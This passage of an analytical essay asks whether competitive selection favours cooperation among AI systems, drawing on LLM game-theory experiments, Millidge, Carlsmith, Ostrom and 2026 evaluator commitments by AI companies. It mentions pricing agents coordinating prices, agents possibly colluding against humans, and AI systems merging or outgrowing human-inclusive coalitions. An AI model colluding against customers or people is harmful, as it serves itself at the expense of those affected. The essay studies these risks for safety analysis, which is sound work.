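Without an added rule, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and everyone's payoff fell. When repetition, a mediator or a contract was added, selection favoured models that used the rule well, and the population ended up cooperating almost completely. This is good evidence for the first premise of the optimistic reply, that cooperators can outcompete defectors under known conditions. The outcome also depended heavily on those conditions, since the models and their instructions stayed the same.

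A model's success also depended on which others were present. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B, a small open model, earned the second-highest payoff when all the models had equal shares of the population. As the shares changed, it did worse relative to the others and finished second from last. Testing models against today's competitors may therefore be a poor way to predict which will spread.

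Reputation did surprisingly little to sustain cooperation. Records of earlier partners should help agents recognise a justified refusal, but the models cooperated slightly less when they had them, though the margins of error overlap. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the public goods and pricing games, all but the Gemini models defected at least half the time in the first round, before any agent had a reputation. A rule that could sustain cooperation is therefore not enough if agents fail to use it. Selection might have corrected this over time, as it may have done for Claude in the donor game, but the researchers could not run the replicator equation on reputation.

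### A disaster shared by one group or by many

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a different version of the collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. A fair share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

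Most of the models hardly responded to the risk. In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where contributing only wastes units. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk, while Grok 4.20 still gave away nearly everything. Contributions that look cooperative may therefore reflect a habit of dividing a target equally rather than a response to the risk.

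Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six Qwen agents almost never reached the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but replacing one of them with a Qwen agent made the group fail in 19 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated those who earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth skips the last round, so the pool stops at 118, 2 short of the target. If the risk is 90%, each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping its remaining units. The five have 20 each, worth 2 on average, and the sixth has 22, worth 2.2. If the sixth had contributed in the last round, all six would have kept 20. Skipping it lost the sixth player most of its own payoff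 but still left it ahead of everyone it competes with.

When the population grew to thirty, still playing in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini instead at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch happened as soon as the population reached seven or eight agents. An agent that made its group fail now competed with agents from groups that had succeeded. This is the effect of local competition that biologists looked for in fig wasps. If all competition takes place within one group, selection can favour an agent that harms the whole group, including itself, as long as the others lose more.

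The result also fits the finding that cooperation collapsed in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. In both studies, cooperation did better when groups were small compared with the population. But an agent that makes a disaster likely usually hurts itself too, so Gemini's success is not evidence that selection favours sacrifice. The winner also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models from the comparison.

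### What the games leave out

In several of these experiments, the trait under selection is an adjective in a prompt, and adjectives predict behaviour only loosely. In the common-pool game with groups of four, strong selection left 88% of users with Selfish programs, yet welfare was 94%, because nearly all of those users had Gemini's version, which harvested with restraint. All three models also interpreted the word "collective" in that game so that their programs were closer to the Selfish ones than to the other Collective ones. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that models were more likely to contribute to a public good when a prompt gave them a group-oriented identity. These results show how models follow instructions about attitude, but not what attitudes a model would have after generations of training under competition, when no prompt specifies one.

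The models' training data also includes writing about these games. The models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may reflect how often the game appears in that data. A model that writes a version of tit-for-tat may be drawing on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, in which case selection only has to preserve a strategy that people had already found. Zúñiga Bolívar partly addressed this concern by using disguised prompts. Cooperation was still the most frequent outcome for all four models, but aggressive agents won more often than with the direct prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their share of wins rose from 2% to 24%.

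In most of the experiments, selection also acted only on a fixed list of programs or models, so no lineage could gradually discover a new way to exploit the others. Researchers decided what earned points and who could copy whom. Willis and colleagues note that their simulated users have no brand loyalty, pay nothing to switch and care only about payoff. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms emerge among language-model agents, warns that the public goods game is highly simplified and omits influences such as leadership, signalling and social identity. These omissions could bias the results in either direction, because real users might abandon a system that treated others badly or might never find out that it did.

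Finally, everyone affected by these games is a player in them, so cooperation always looks good because it cannot harm anyone outside the game. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that people would not want agents to collude against humans, but their donor game includes no humans. In a market, cooperation between sellers can harm customers. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which two pricing agents learnt to coordinate their prices, which would count as successful cooperation if only the two sellers were considered.

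## Whether the cooperation that survives preserves what people value

The fifth premise of the optimistic reply is that the cooperation selection favours will include humans and preserve what they value. This premise could fail even if AI systems cooperated extremely well, because two pricing agents that keep prices high are cooperating, as are two friends who look after each other's children. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave reasons to believe something like this premise in a talk in San Diego on 3 December 2025, where he argued that harsh competition produced human values.

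### Values as products of competition

Millidge asks what would happen to human values if trillions of AI systems competed and none became dominant. Scott Alexander argues that they would all become identical maximisers of their own spread. Millidge first replies with the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean with few distinct habitats without any single species replacing the rest. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, so species specialise, and each new species creates openings for more. When a species becomes common, its competitors and enemies also gain more by exploiting its particular weaknesses, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

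Plankton are evidence that competition need not make everything alike, but they presumably have no values to lose, so Millidge's main argument is about people. Humans evolved under the same competitive pressure as every other species, so a theory in which this pressure destroys everything worth having must be wrong somewhere. People who band together can overpower people who fight alone, and he traces several emotions to this advantage. Affection and friendship bring help in bad times. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone powerful enough to ignore agreements. He doubts that these drives are peculiar to humans, because many other mammals have similar ones.

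Societies then turned the drives into ideas they could teach, such as charity, duty and justice. Millidge counts liberalism among these ideas, because it lets people who disagree about religion trade instead of fighting, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI systems that faced the same problems might find similar solutions. Language models have already learnt these ideas from human writing, which gives them a head start.

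The argument explains where some values came from, but a value that arose under one set of conditions may not survive under another. Selection might also have solved the same problems differently. One commenter on the talk imagined social instincts that differ from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Anger at rule-breakers also protects whatever rules a group has, since punishment can stabilise cruel norms as well as kind ones.

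### Six conditions

Millidge does not claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He lists six conditions for them and asks whether AI systems will meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What may change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain individuals | One system may outgrow every coalition |
| Positive-sum dealings | Both sides can gain from trade | Systems with a single goal may have little to trade |
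| A need to prevent defection and deception | Many values exist to deter cheats | Perfect monitoring may make those values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Memories may improve |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | Systems may share internal states directly |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on general rules | Systems may calculate every case afresh |

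Millidge expects AI systems to remember and communicate better than humans, so his doubts concern the other four conditions. Where he explains why memory matters, the transcript says that forgiving tit-for-tat starts by not cooperating, but it actually starts by cooperating. If both players opened with defection and then copied each other, they would keep defecting until one of them forgave. Millidge credits the workshop's organisers with the transcript, so the error may be theirs.

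The distribution of power matters because weaker agents can form a coalition against a stronger one. An agent with 30% of all military force is stronger than any of seven others with 10% each, but weaker than the seven together. Millidge expects much of the politics among AI systems to happen in situations like this, where an agent is stronger than any other but weaker than the rest combined. But coalitions have a reason to include only those who add to their strength. If people held a tiny fraction of the total force, a balance among the AI systems would do little to protect them. Another commenter suspected that competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and found humans' treatment of other species discouraging.

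Trade depends on what the parties want. People want many things and value each one less as they get more of it, so they nearly always have something to exchange. An AI system that cared only about paper clips and another that cared only about staplers would compete for the same steel. Long lives could intensify this competition if they let each system pursue its one goal indefinitely. They could also encourage cooperation, because partners gain more from it when they expect to keep meeting.

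Perfect monitoring would eliminate defection. If AI systems could read one another's internal states, none could lie, and cooperation might become almost total. Millidge thinks this could be a good outcome, but cooperation would then no longer depend on many human values, just as a town where theft is impossible doesn't depend on its residents' honesty.

Limited computation bears most directly on whether agents hold values at all. Millidge regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut, because stealing usually brings retaliation and finding the exceptions takes more thought than it is worth. Suppose 2% of opportunities to steal are perfectly safe and each of these would bring in 10. Someone who never steals gives up an average of 0.2 per opportunity. If examining each opportunity takes time and effort worth 0.5, the honest agent does better than one who examines them all. If it takes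 only 0.05, the calculating agent does better. Making thinking easier would then favour agents that are honest only when honesty benefits them. Millidge imagines a civilisation of such agents endlessly calculating the best time to defect, though that time may never come.

### Merged minds

In the most speculative part of the talk, Millidge considers AI systems that stop being separate agents. He argues that empires stop growing because rulers have to rely on other people. A general sent to conquer a province may want to be pharaoh himself, and officials may keep the taxes they collect. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without these coordination problems, minds might join into much larger ones, as single cells once joined into bodies.

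He thinks one merged mind might absorb all the others, or minds might come together for a task and separate afterwards, as slime-mould cells do. Some members might start reproducing for themselves, which he calls "mind cancer". Distance would also limit what a mind could do. He estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a human, while one spread around a star would have a thought every few minutes. A mind that wanted to settle another star system would have to send a successor, whose values might drift from its own.

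Millidge is fairly hopeful about what a merged mind would value. Other minds will join only if it offers them something they want, so its aims should reflect those of its members. He wonders whether very different minds could agree to join on terms something like liberalism.

But these terms would also reflect bargaining power. A commenter described a merger between a mind that wants paper clips and has 99% of the bargaining power and a mind that wants staples and has 1%. The new mind cares 99% about paper clips and 1% about staples, and both sides may still be better off than before. People who brought little power to such a merger would get little weight in the new mind's aims, and parts that joined to form new individuals have historically lost autonomy. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems so that people can take part, but he admits he has no good answers.

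### A cartel, a friendship and the care of the helpless

Arguments that competition preserves values often conflate three things that selection affects differently: cooperative behaviour, caring about others for their own sake, and valuing things that help nobody compete, such as leisure, art and the care of powerless people.

A cartel is cooperative only in its behaviour. Suppose two firms make a product for 6 a unit, and competition would hold the price there. Customers buy 400 units at that price, and demand falls steadily to zero at a price of 10. If the firms agree to charge 8 instead, they sell 200 units and make a joint profit of 400. Customers lose 600, of which 400 is the extra money they pay and 200 is the net benefit of purchases they no longer make. A firm that slightly undercuts its partner takes almost the whole 400 once, then earns nothing if the partner retaliates for good.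 Keeping to the agreement earns each firm 200 a round, so the cartel holds whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/2. The prospect of future dealings, which can also keep two traders honest with each other, here sustains an agreement that harms customers.

A friend keeps helping even when the exchange of favours no longer benefits them. Suppose two people have helped each other for years, and each favour gives the recipient 3 units of benefit and takes 1 from the giver. Helping is worthwhile for the giver as long as the chance of another meeting is at least a third. Then one of them falls gravely ill, and the chance drops to a tenth. A partner who helped only for the return favours now stops visiting, though until then they had behaved just as a friend would.

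Selection can still favour the friend if others can recognise loyalty. At these payoffs, one extra partnership that lasts ten rounds yields 20, enough to make up for twenty visits to the sickbed. AI systems able to read each other's internal states might preserve real attachment in this way, because a partner who will never desert is worth more than one who is calculating when to. But selection would then favour attachment to useful partners, who might not include people.

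A commenter on Millidge's talk made a similar distinction. The commenter argued that people drop learnt habits as soon as the habits stop working, as teenagers stop asking for lifts once they can drive. A habit of cooperating that someone adopted because it was useful is therefore almost as fragile as cooperation based on a fresh calculation each time. On this view, only caring about a friend for the friend's own sake counts as real friendship, and evolution built such caring into humans but may not build it into machines.

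Care for people who can give nothing back has the weakest support. Someone with advanced dementia and no family cannot return a favour, and the carer is not a relative, so neither kinship nor repeated interaction would make up for the carer's effort. People may still support such care because they could need it one day, because they admire those who provide it, or because sympathy that evolved among relatives and partners extends to others too. The first reason is a form of insurance that an AI system does not need, since it will not become a frail human. Admiration helps only if other agents also admire carers. Sympathy for the helpless could last as a by-product, but any lineage that came to limit its sympathy to useful partners would save resources.

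### Values that put their holders at a disadvantage

Even small savings of this kind add up. Suppose two lineages of AI systems start out equal. One reinvests its whole surplus and grows by 10% per period. The other spends a twentieth of its surplus on art or care and grows by 9.5%. The first is ten times as large as the second after about 505 periods, which is about five centuries if a period is a year and seventeen months if it is a day.

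The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this danger in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. He suggested that music, dancing, humour and sport, which take up much of people's time, may have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake. A good dancer, for example, shows health and coordination that a sick person could not imitate. If a test could easily certify the same qualities, people who skipped the dancing would have an advantage. The monitoring that Millidge imagines would be a test of this kind. Bostrom also considered whether consciousness might disappear if specialised programs that experience nothing could do all the work that conscious minds do now.

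Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, argued in 2025 that several worries about goodness and competition need different answers. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive, but this does not mean that human values will become so too. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children do none of the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their values. Another worry is that AI systems that pursue good ends may be harder to build than systems that pursue something easy to measure, which is a technical problem. A third is that rivals may waste resources in an arms race they would all prefer to avoid, which gives them a shared interest in an agreement. Carlsmith thinks better technology will often make such agreements possible.

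In his hardest case, none of these problems remains, and good values still put their holders at a disadvantage. The usual answer is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent that wants a world full of happy people can do whatever a paper-clip maximiser does to gather resources, and act differently only when using them. In the earlier example, the second lineage would put off art and care until it was secure, and so grow as fast as the first.

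Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn everything there to get to the next one 1% sooner. A paper-clip maximiser would not want to do this, because it needs the galaxy for paper clips, so it could agree with others to go more slowly. A locust values the race itself and would gain nothing from such an agreement. Agents with good values cannot copy the locust without destroying what they were trying to save. If they postpone what they value for as long as the locusts compete, they may never get to it.

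Agents also face more ordinary disadvantages if they refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, or if they have fragile humans to protect. Agents that reflect before acting, or check that their successors share their values, lose time to those that don't.

How much this matters depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, a group facing a rival twice its size can defend itself with a fifth of what it has and spend much of the rest as it likes. If the rival grew to ten times the group's size, the group would need everything it has for defence. Carlsmith is also unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be. They would still need science and spaceships, and they might be conscious if any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware agent is. But he thinks a terrible world is plausible enough that people should not simply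 let competition run.

Millidge and Carlsmith could both be right about the values they each discuss most. Fairness and honesty help groups work together, so competition puts some pressure on groups to keep them. Leisure and care for the powerless mostly don't help in this way. The main question is how much of what people value does.

### What slack can protect

Weaker competition might directly protect values that put their holders at a disadvantage. It leaves slack, which is room to be less than optimal and still survive, such as the spare food that let Alexander's rats make art. In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander (2020) treats slack mainly as a way to become more competitive in the long run.

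He imagines a planet of blind animals on which an eye needs three parts. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food, and none is useful without the other two. Under perfectly strict competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. They can evolve if chance sometimes outweighs selection. A standard formula gives a mutation with a 1% disadvantage about a 1.2% chance of taking over an asexual population of 50, compared with 2% for a harmless mutation. In a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation's chance is about one in 24 billion.

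No animal can provide this slack for itself, because it would lose to its neighbours if it competed less hard. Alexander therefore calls slack a group selection problem. Groups with enforceable rules can sometimes solve it. For example, a researcher who faces a review every year cannot risk a ten-year project, so a university that grants tenure may make more discoveries than a stricter rival. Alexander says Japan similarly used tariffs after the Second World War to protect its carmakers until they could beat American ones.

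Selection at two levels can create slack, but only as much as helps the group win. Tenure, for example, would spread because of the discoveries it produced. If a university found a way to get the same discoveries without leaving anyone free to pursue useless interests, competition would favour that method instead.

Millidge is more sceptical of slack. He argues that most changes away from an optimum are bad, so relaxed selection tends to produce random drift towards strange things that people do not value. A commenter on Alexander's essay made a related point about the eye. Evolution can change an organism in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step, so it would almost never produce a whole eye if partial eyes gave no benefit.

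Both objections concern undirected change. People do not usually spend free time at random, and someone who uses a spare afternoon to paint or visit a sick neighbour is acting on values they already hold. Drift is a bigger problem over generations, because slack lets people act on their values but does not ensure that their descendants, or the AI systems that succeed them, will share them.

### Cooperation without people

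In the discussion of Millidge's talk, a commenter argued that no natural force, including slack and competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, but replied that competition can produce goodness in some circumstances, as it did in human evolution. He still thought that cooperation might emerge from many starting points, but conceded that it "doesn't have to involve humans" and need not match the values people think of as good.

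This concession removes most of the support his argument could give to the fifth premise. Carlsmith illustrates why with markets, which serve the preferences of those who can pay. A machine that wants staples and a machine that wants paper clips could make excellent trades in a world where nobody is conscious. Another commenter on Millidge's talk made the point about corporations. They have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful to people, but the commenter did not care about corporations for their own sake and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.

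## Coordination by design rather than by selection

A weaker form of the optimistic reply is that selection favours cooperation when people set the right conditions, not that cooperation will win by itself. The same system can produce defection in a randomly mixed population and cooperation among regular partners. The outcome depends on three things that people can change: how likely the parties are to meet again (w), how their contacts are arranged, and how well cooperators find each other (r).

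### Policies that follow from the models

If cooperation depends on future dealings, institutions that keep the same parties in contact should help. Examples are professional associations, standing diplomatic channels and regulators that keep inspecting a company after licensing it. Slowing a risky process also gives the parties more chances to respond to one another. If cooperators do better in clusters, committed organisations could deal mainly with each other, and reformers could start with the best-connected members of a network. Audits, certification and published track records help cooperators recognise each other and so raise r. Customers and suppliers must also be able to leave a bad partner, which a monopoly prevents.

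These policies are sensible, but the formulas support some of them less than it appears. The usual condition for repeated play, w above (T − R)/(T − P), keeps out constant defectors but not always players who alternate between defecting and cooperating. Even when relationships last a long time, a few reciprocators in a randomly mixed population of defectors die out. A higher w therefore protects existing cooperation but does not start it. Raising r above c/b, by contrast, favours cooperators even when they are rare.

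Under the network condition, b/c > k, a close alliance in which everyone deals with everyone else makes cooperation harder because it raises k, the number of neighbours. But the formula assumes a population much larger than k, so it does not apply to half a dozen AI companies that all compete with each other.

The case for starting with the best-connected members comes from simulations in which a few hubs have far more neighbours than anyone else. Neighbours copy a successful hub, so a hub that cooperates gains from their cooperation, while one that defects soon has nobody left to exploit. A chip manufacturer is a hub for AI companies, but it influences them through its terms of sale rather than by having them copy its strategy.

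Freedom to leave may also fail to help cooperators when they are very rare or very common. Audits can do better if they expose defectors before anyone deals with them. But neither helps when a benefit reaches everyone equally, because r is then zero.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Villagers who share a pasture face a local version of that problem. Each farmer gains by adding a cow, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that this leads to ruinous overuse. Many scholars concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users often manage without either. For her doctorate, she studied water users in southern California who eventually regulated their own pumping and kept seawater out of the groundwater. In 1990 she drew eight design principles from cases around the world, and this work later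 won her a Nobel Prize in economics.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 cases. They split three of the principles in two, which gives the eleven rows below. Each row covers only the cases with clear information on that point.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
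|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
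| Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments respect the group's right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Of the principles, making monitors accountable to users has the strongest support. In one Nepalese forest, every household helped to pay two guards, and the users supervised them. In another, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study. Having several layers of organisation has the weakest support, and its association with success narrowly missed statistical significance. This weakens the case for applying the principles to companies or states, where cooperation has to link many groups.

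The principles work best in combination. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases and counted a group as successful only if it had also avoided conflict and distrust. Successful groups had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and unsuccessful groups had 4.3. Any single feature was a poor predictor of success. However, only 27 of the cases had complete information, and the new coding sometimes differed from the old.

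These comparisons cannot show that adopting the principles causes success. Groups that already trust one another may find it easier to agree on rules, and the groups that fail worst may disappear before anyone studies them. Success or failure can also determine which rules a group adopts. In a study of 95 Indian forests cited by Cox and colleagues, Agrawal and Chhatre found guards more often where forests were in poor condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards to rescue a failing forest.

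In *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013), Wilson, Ostrom and Cox explained the principles in terms of multilevel selection. When benefits match contributions, members of a group differ less in payoff, so selection within the group is weaker. Drawing straws for a dangerous job has a similar effect, because everyone has the same chance of being picked. Shared decisions and fair settlement of disputes stop some members from imposing losses on others. When a group can expel a member with little loss to itself, a gentle reminder is often enough, so it rarely has to expel anyone. Under these rules, a member can do better mainly by helping the whole group do better.

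Close relatives, proven friends, and people in an emergency that gives nobody much reason to cheat may not need such rules. Most other groups need them but do not adopt them automatically. The successful groups Ostrom studied often found them by trial and error, without knowing why they worked.

Wilson and his colleagues therefore tried designing a group. They helped a high school in Binghamton, New York, set up a programme for students who had failed at least three classes in the previous year. The students had a shared location, agreed norms and a say in some activities, and they faced penalties that started mild. In a randomised comparison, they greatly outperformed similar students on state exams and did about as well as the district's average student. This is better evidence of causation than the forests and fisheries provide. But the programme also made school safer and more enjoyable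 day to day, so the result does not show how much the design principles contributed.

Like punishment, the principles can serve a bad purpose. A price-fixing cartel could have clear membership, fair shares, accountable monitors and graduated penalties, and these would help it exploit its customers for longer.

### Rönn's reputational markets

Kristian Rönn wants to extend reputation to the whole economy. In the third part of his series on *The Darwinian Trap*, he sets aside kinship, direct reciprocity and networks as too limited in reach, which leaves reputation and a central power that punishes defectors. He calls the central power option multilevel selection, although the term usually means something else. He prefers reputation because he fears that a world government set up only to prevent catastrophe could become a total surveillance state.

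In his proposal, people state what they value and choose several measures of it. Using several measures makes the result harder to manipulate. Forecasters then bet on how a particular company will affect those measures, and a weighted sum of the forecasts becomes the company's score. Anyone who does business with a low-scoring company loses points too.

Suppose forecasters expect an AI company to enable a terrorist attack. The chip manufacturer TSMC might stop supplying it for fear that ASML would stop selling TSMC the machines it needs. ASML might insist on this because it needs money from pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries. Rönn calls the companies and funds that can block a technology in this way "governance nodes".

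Each party in the chain will act only if it expects the next one to act. If TSMC earns 10 from the AI company, it will drop that customer only if keeping it would cost TSMC more than 10 elsewhere. The rule against dealing with low scorers resembles Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategies, in which people punish those who fail to punish. Such a rule can enforce a flawed score as firmly as a sound one, so the system depends on the quality of the scores.

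Investors already use scores for companies' environmental and social conduct, but Rönn reports that different agencies' scores have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with at least 94% for credit ratings. Companies can also raise these scores by making promises. He expects forecasts to do better because bettors lose money when they are wrong. Forecast markets work for things that happen every year, such as emissions or workplace deaths, but they work poorly for rare disasters, and they cannot pay people who correctly predicted a disaster that killed everyone.

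The plan also relies on bottlenecks. TSMC can discipline AI companies only while they cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere, and the same lack of alternatives limits everyone's freedom to leave a bad supplier. Rönn accepts that reputational markets are not enough by themselves. He also supports laws such as the EU's AI Act and concludes that the world needs both centralised and decentralised methods.

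### What AI companies promised in 2026

AI companies have tried to set some of these conditions for themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop that pledge and make any pause depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. If every company followed such a rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

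In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, President Trump presented an accord that encourages AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and does not specify who will pay the evaluators or what they may see.

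Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so its independence may be hard to establish.

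The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it removes confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

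OpenAI also fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they are right, evaluators may find it harder to get candid answers from staff, regardless of the access their contracts give them.

Both companies had made a start by late November. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House accord, but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge of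 employee-level access. Anthropic therefore seems closer to keeping its word, though the evidence is its own announcement.

The arrangement is incomplete by Ostrom's standards. Each company chooses its own evaluators, as if each farmer chose the guard for his own field. If all the companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, the arrangement would be closer to that of the well-run Nepalese forest. Evaluators can publish what they find, but the voluntary accord sets no escalating penalties for a company that ignores them.

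### Whether the promises are selected, reciprocal or chosen

Competition could sustain these promises if customers, employees or investors preferred companies that allowed evaluation. Those companies would then grow, and others would copy them. This may yet happen, but it cannot explain how the practice began, because OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge before either company could have seen any effect on its business.

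Reciprocity could also support cooperation, and some conditions favor it. The leading companies are few, watch one another closely, and expect to compete for years. In the condition wb ≥ c, w is now the chance that the race is still open after the current round. If b = 3 and c = 1, a company has reason to hold back as long as that chance is at least a third. A company that believes it is about to gain a permanent lead has little reason to keep holding back. Cooperation is also harder with several companies. If six companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%.

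A company could promise to pause for as long as its rivals do. Such a promise might hold between equally matched companies, whereas Anthropic's February rule requires a lead. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming to each company that the others had paused. But the September pledges concerned access for evaluators, not a joint pause, and a company can match a rival's promise without making its own conduct depend on what the rival does.

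The simplest explanation is that the companies' leaders chose to make these promises, perhaps from conviction, under public pressure or in the hope of influencing later laws. Rules chosen this way can be good, and people have to choose them in advance when learning from failure would be too dangerous. But leaders can reverse them, as Anthropic did in February, and competition gives them a reason to do so whenever a rule slows them down.

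A rule can spread without much help if competition rewards following it, but otherwise it has to be enforced. Suppose skipping a safety check is worth $100 million to a company and evaluators detect a quarter of violations. The company can expect to gain by skipping the check unless a detected violation costs it more than $400 million through fines, lost customers or suppliers refusing to deal with it. Reporting violations therefore won't deter the company unless others act on the reports.

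Even Ostrom's approach often relies on outside force. Wilson and colleagues describe a group in Buffalo, New York, that organised residents block by block to restore a declining neighbourhood. The residents tried persuasion first, but a city housing court dealt with owners who still refused to repair their buildings. National governments could likewise enforce rules on AI companies within their borders. But governments also compete, and one that expects its companies to fall behind foreign rivals has a reason not to enforce those rules.
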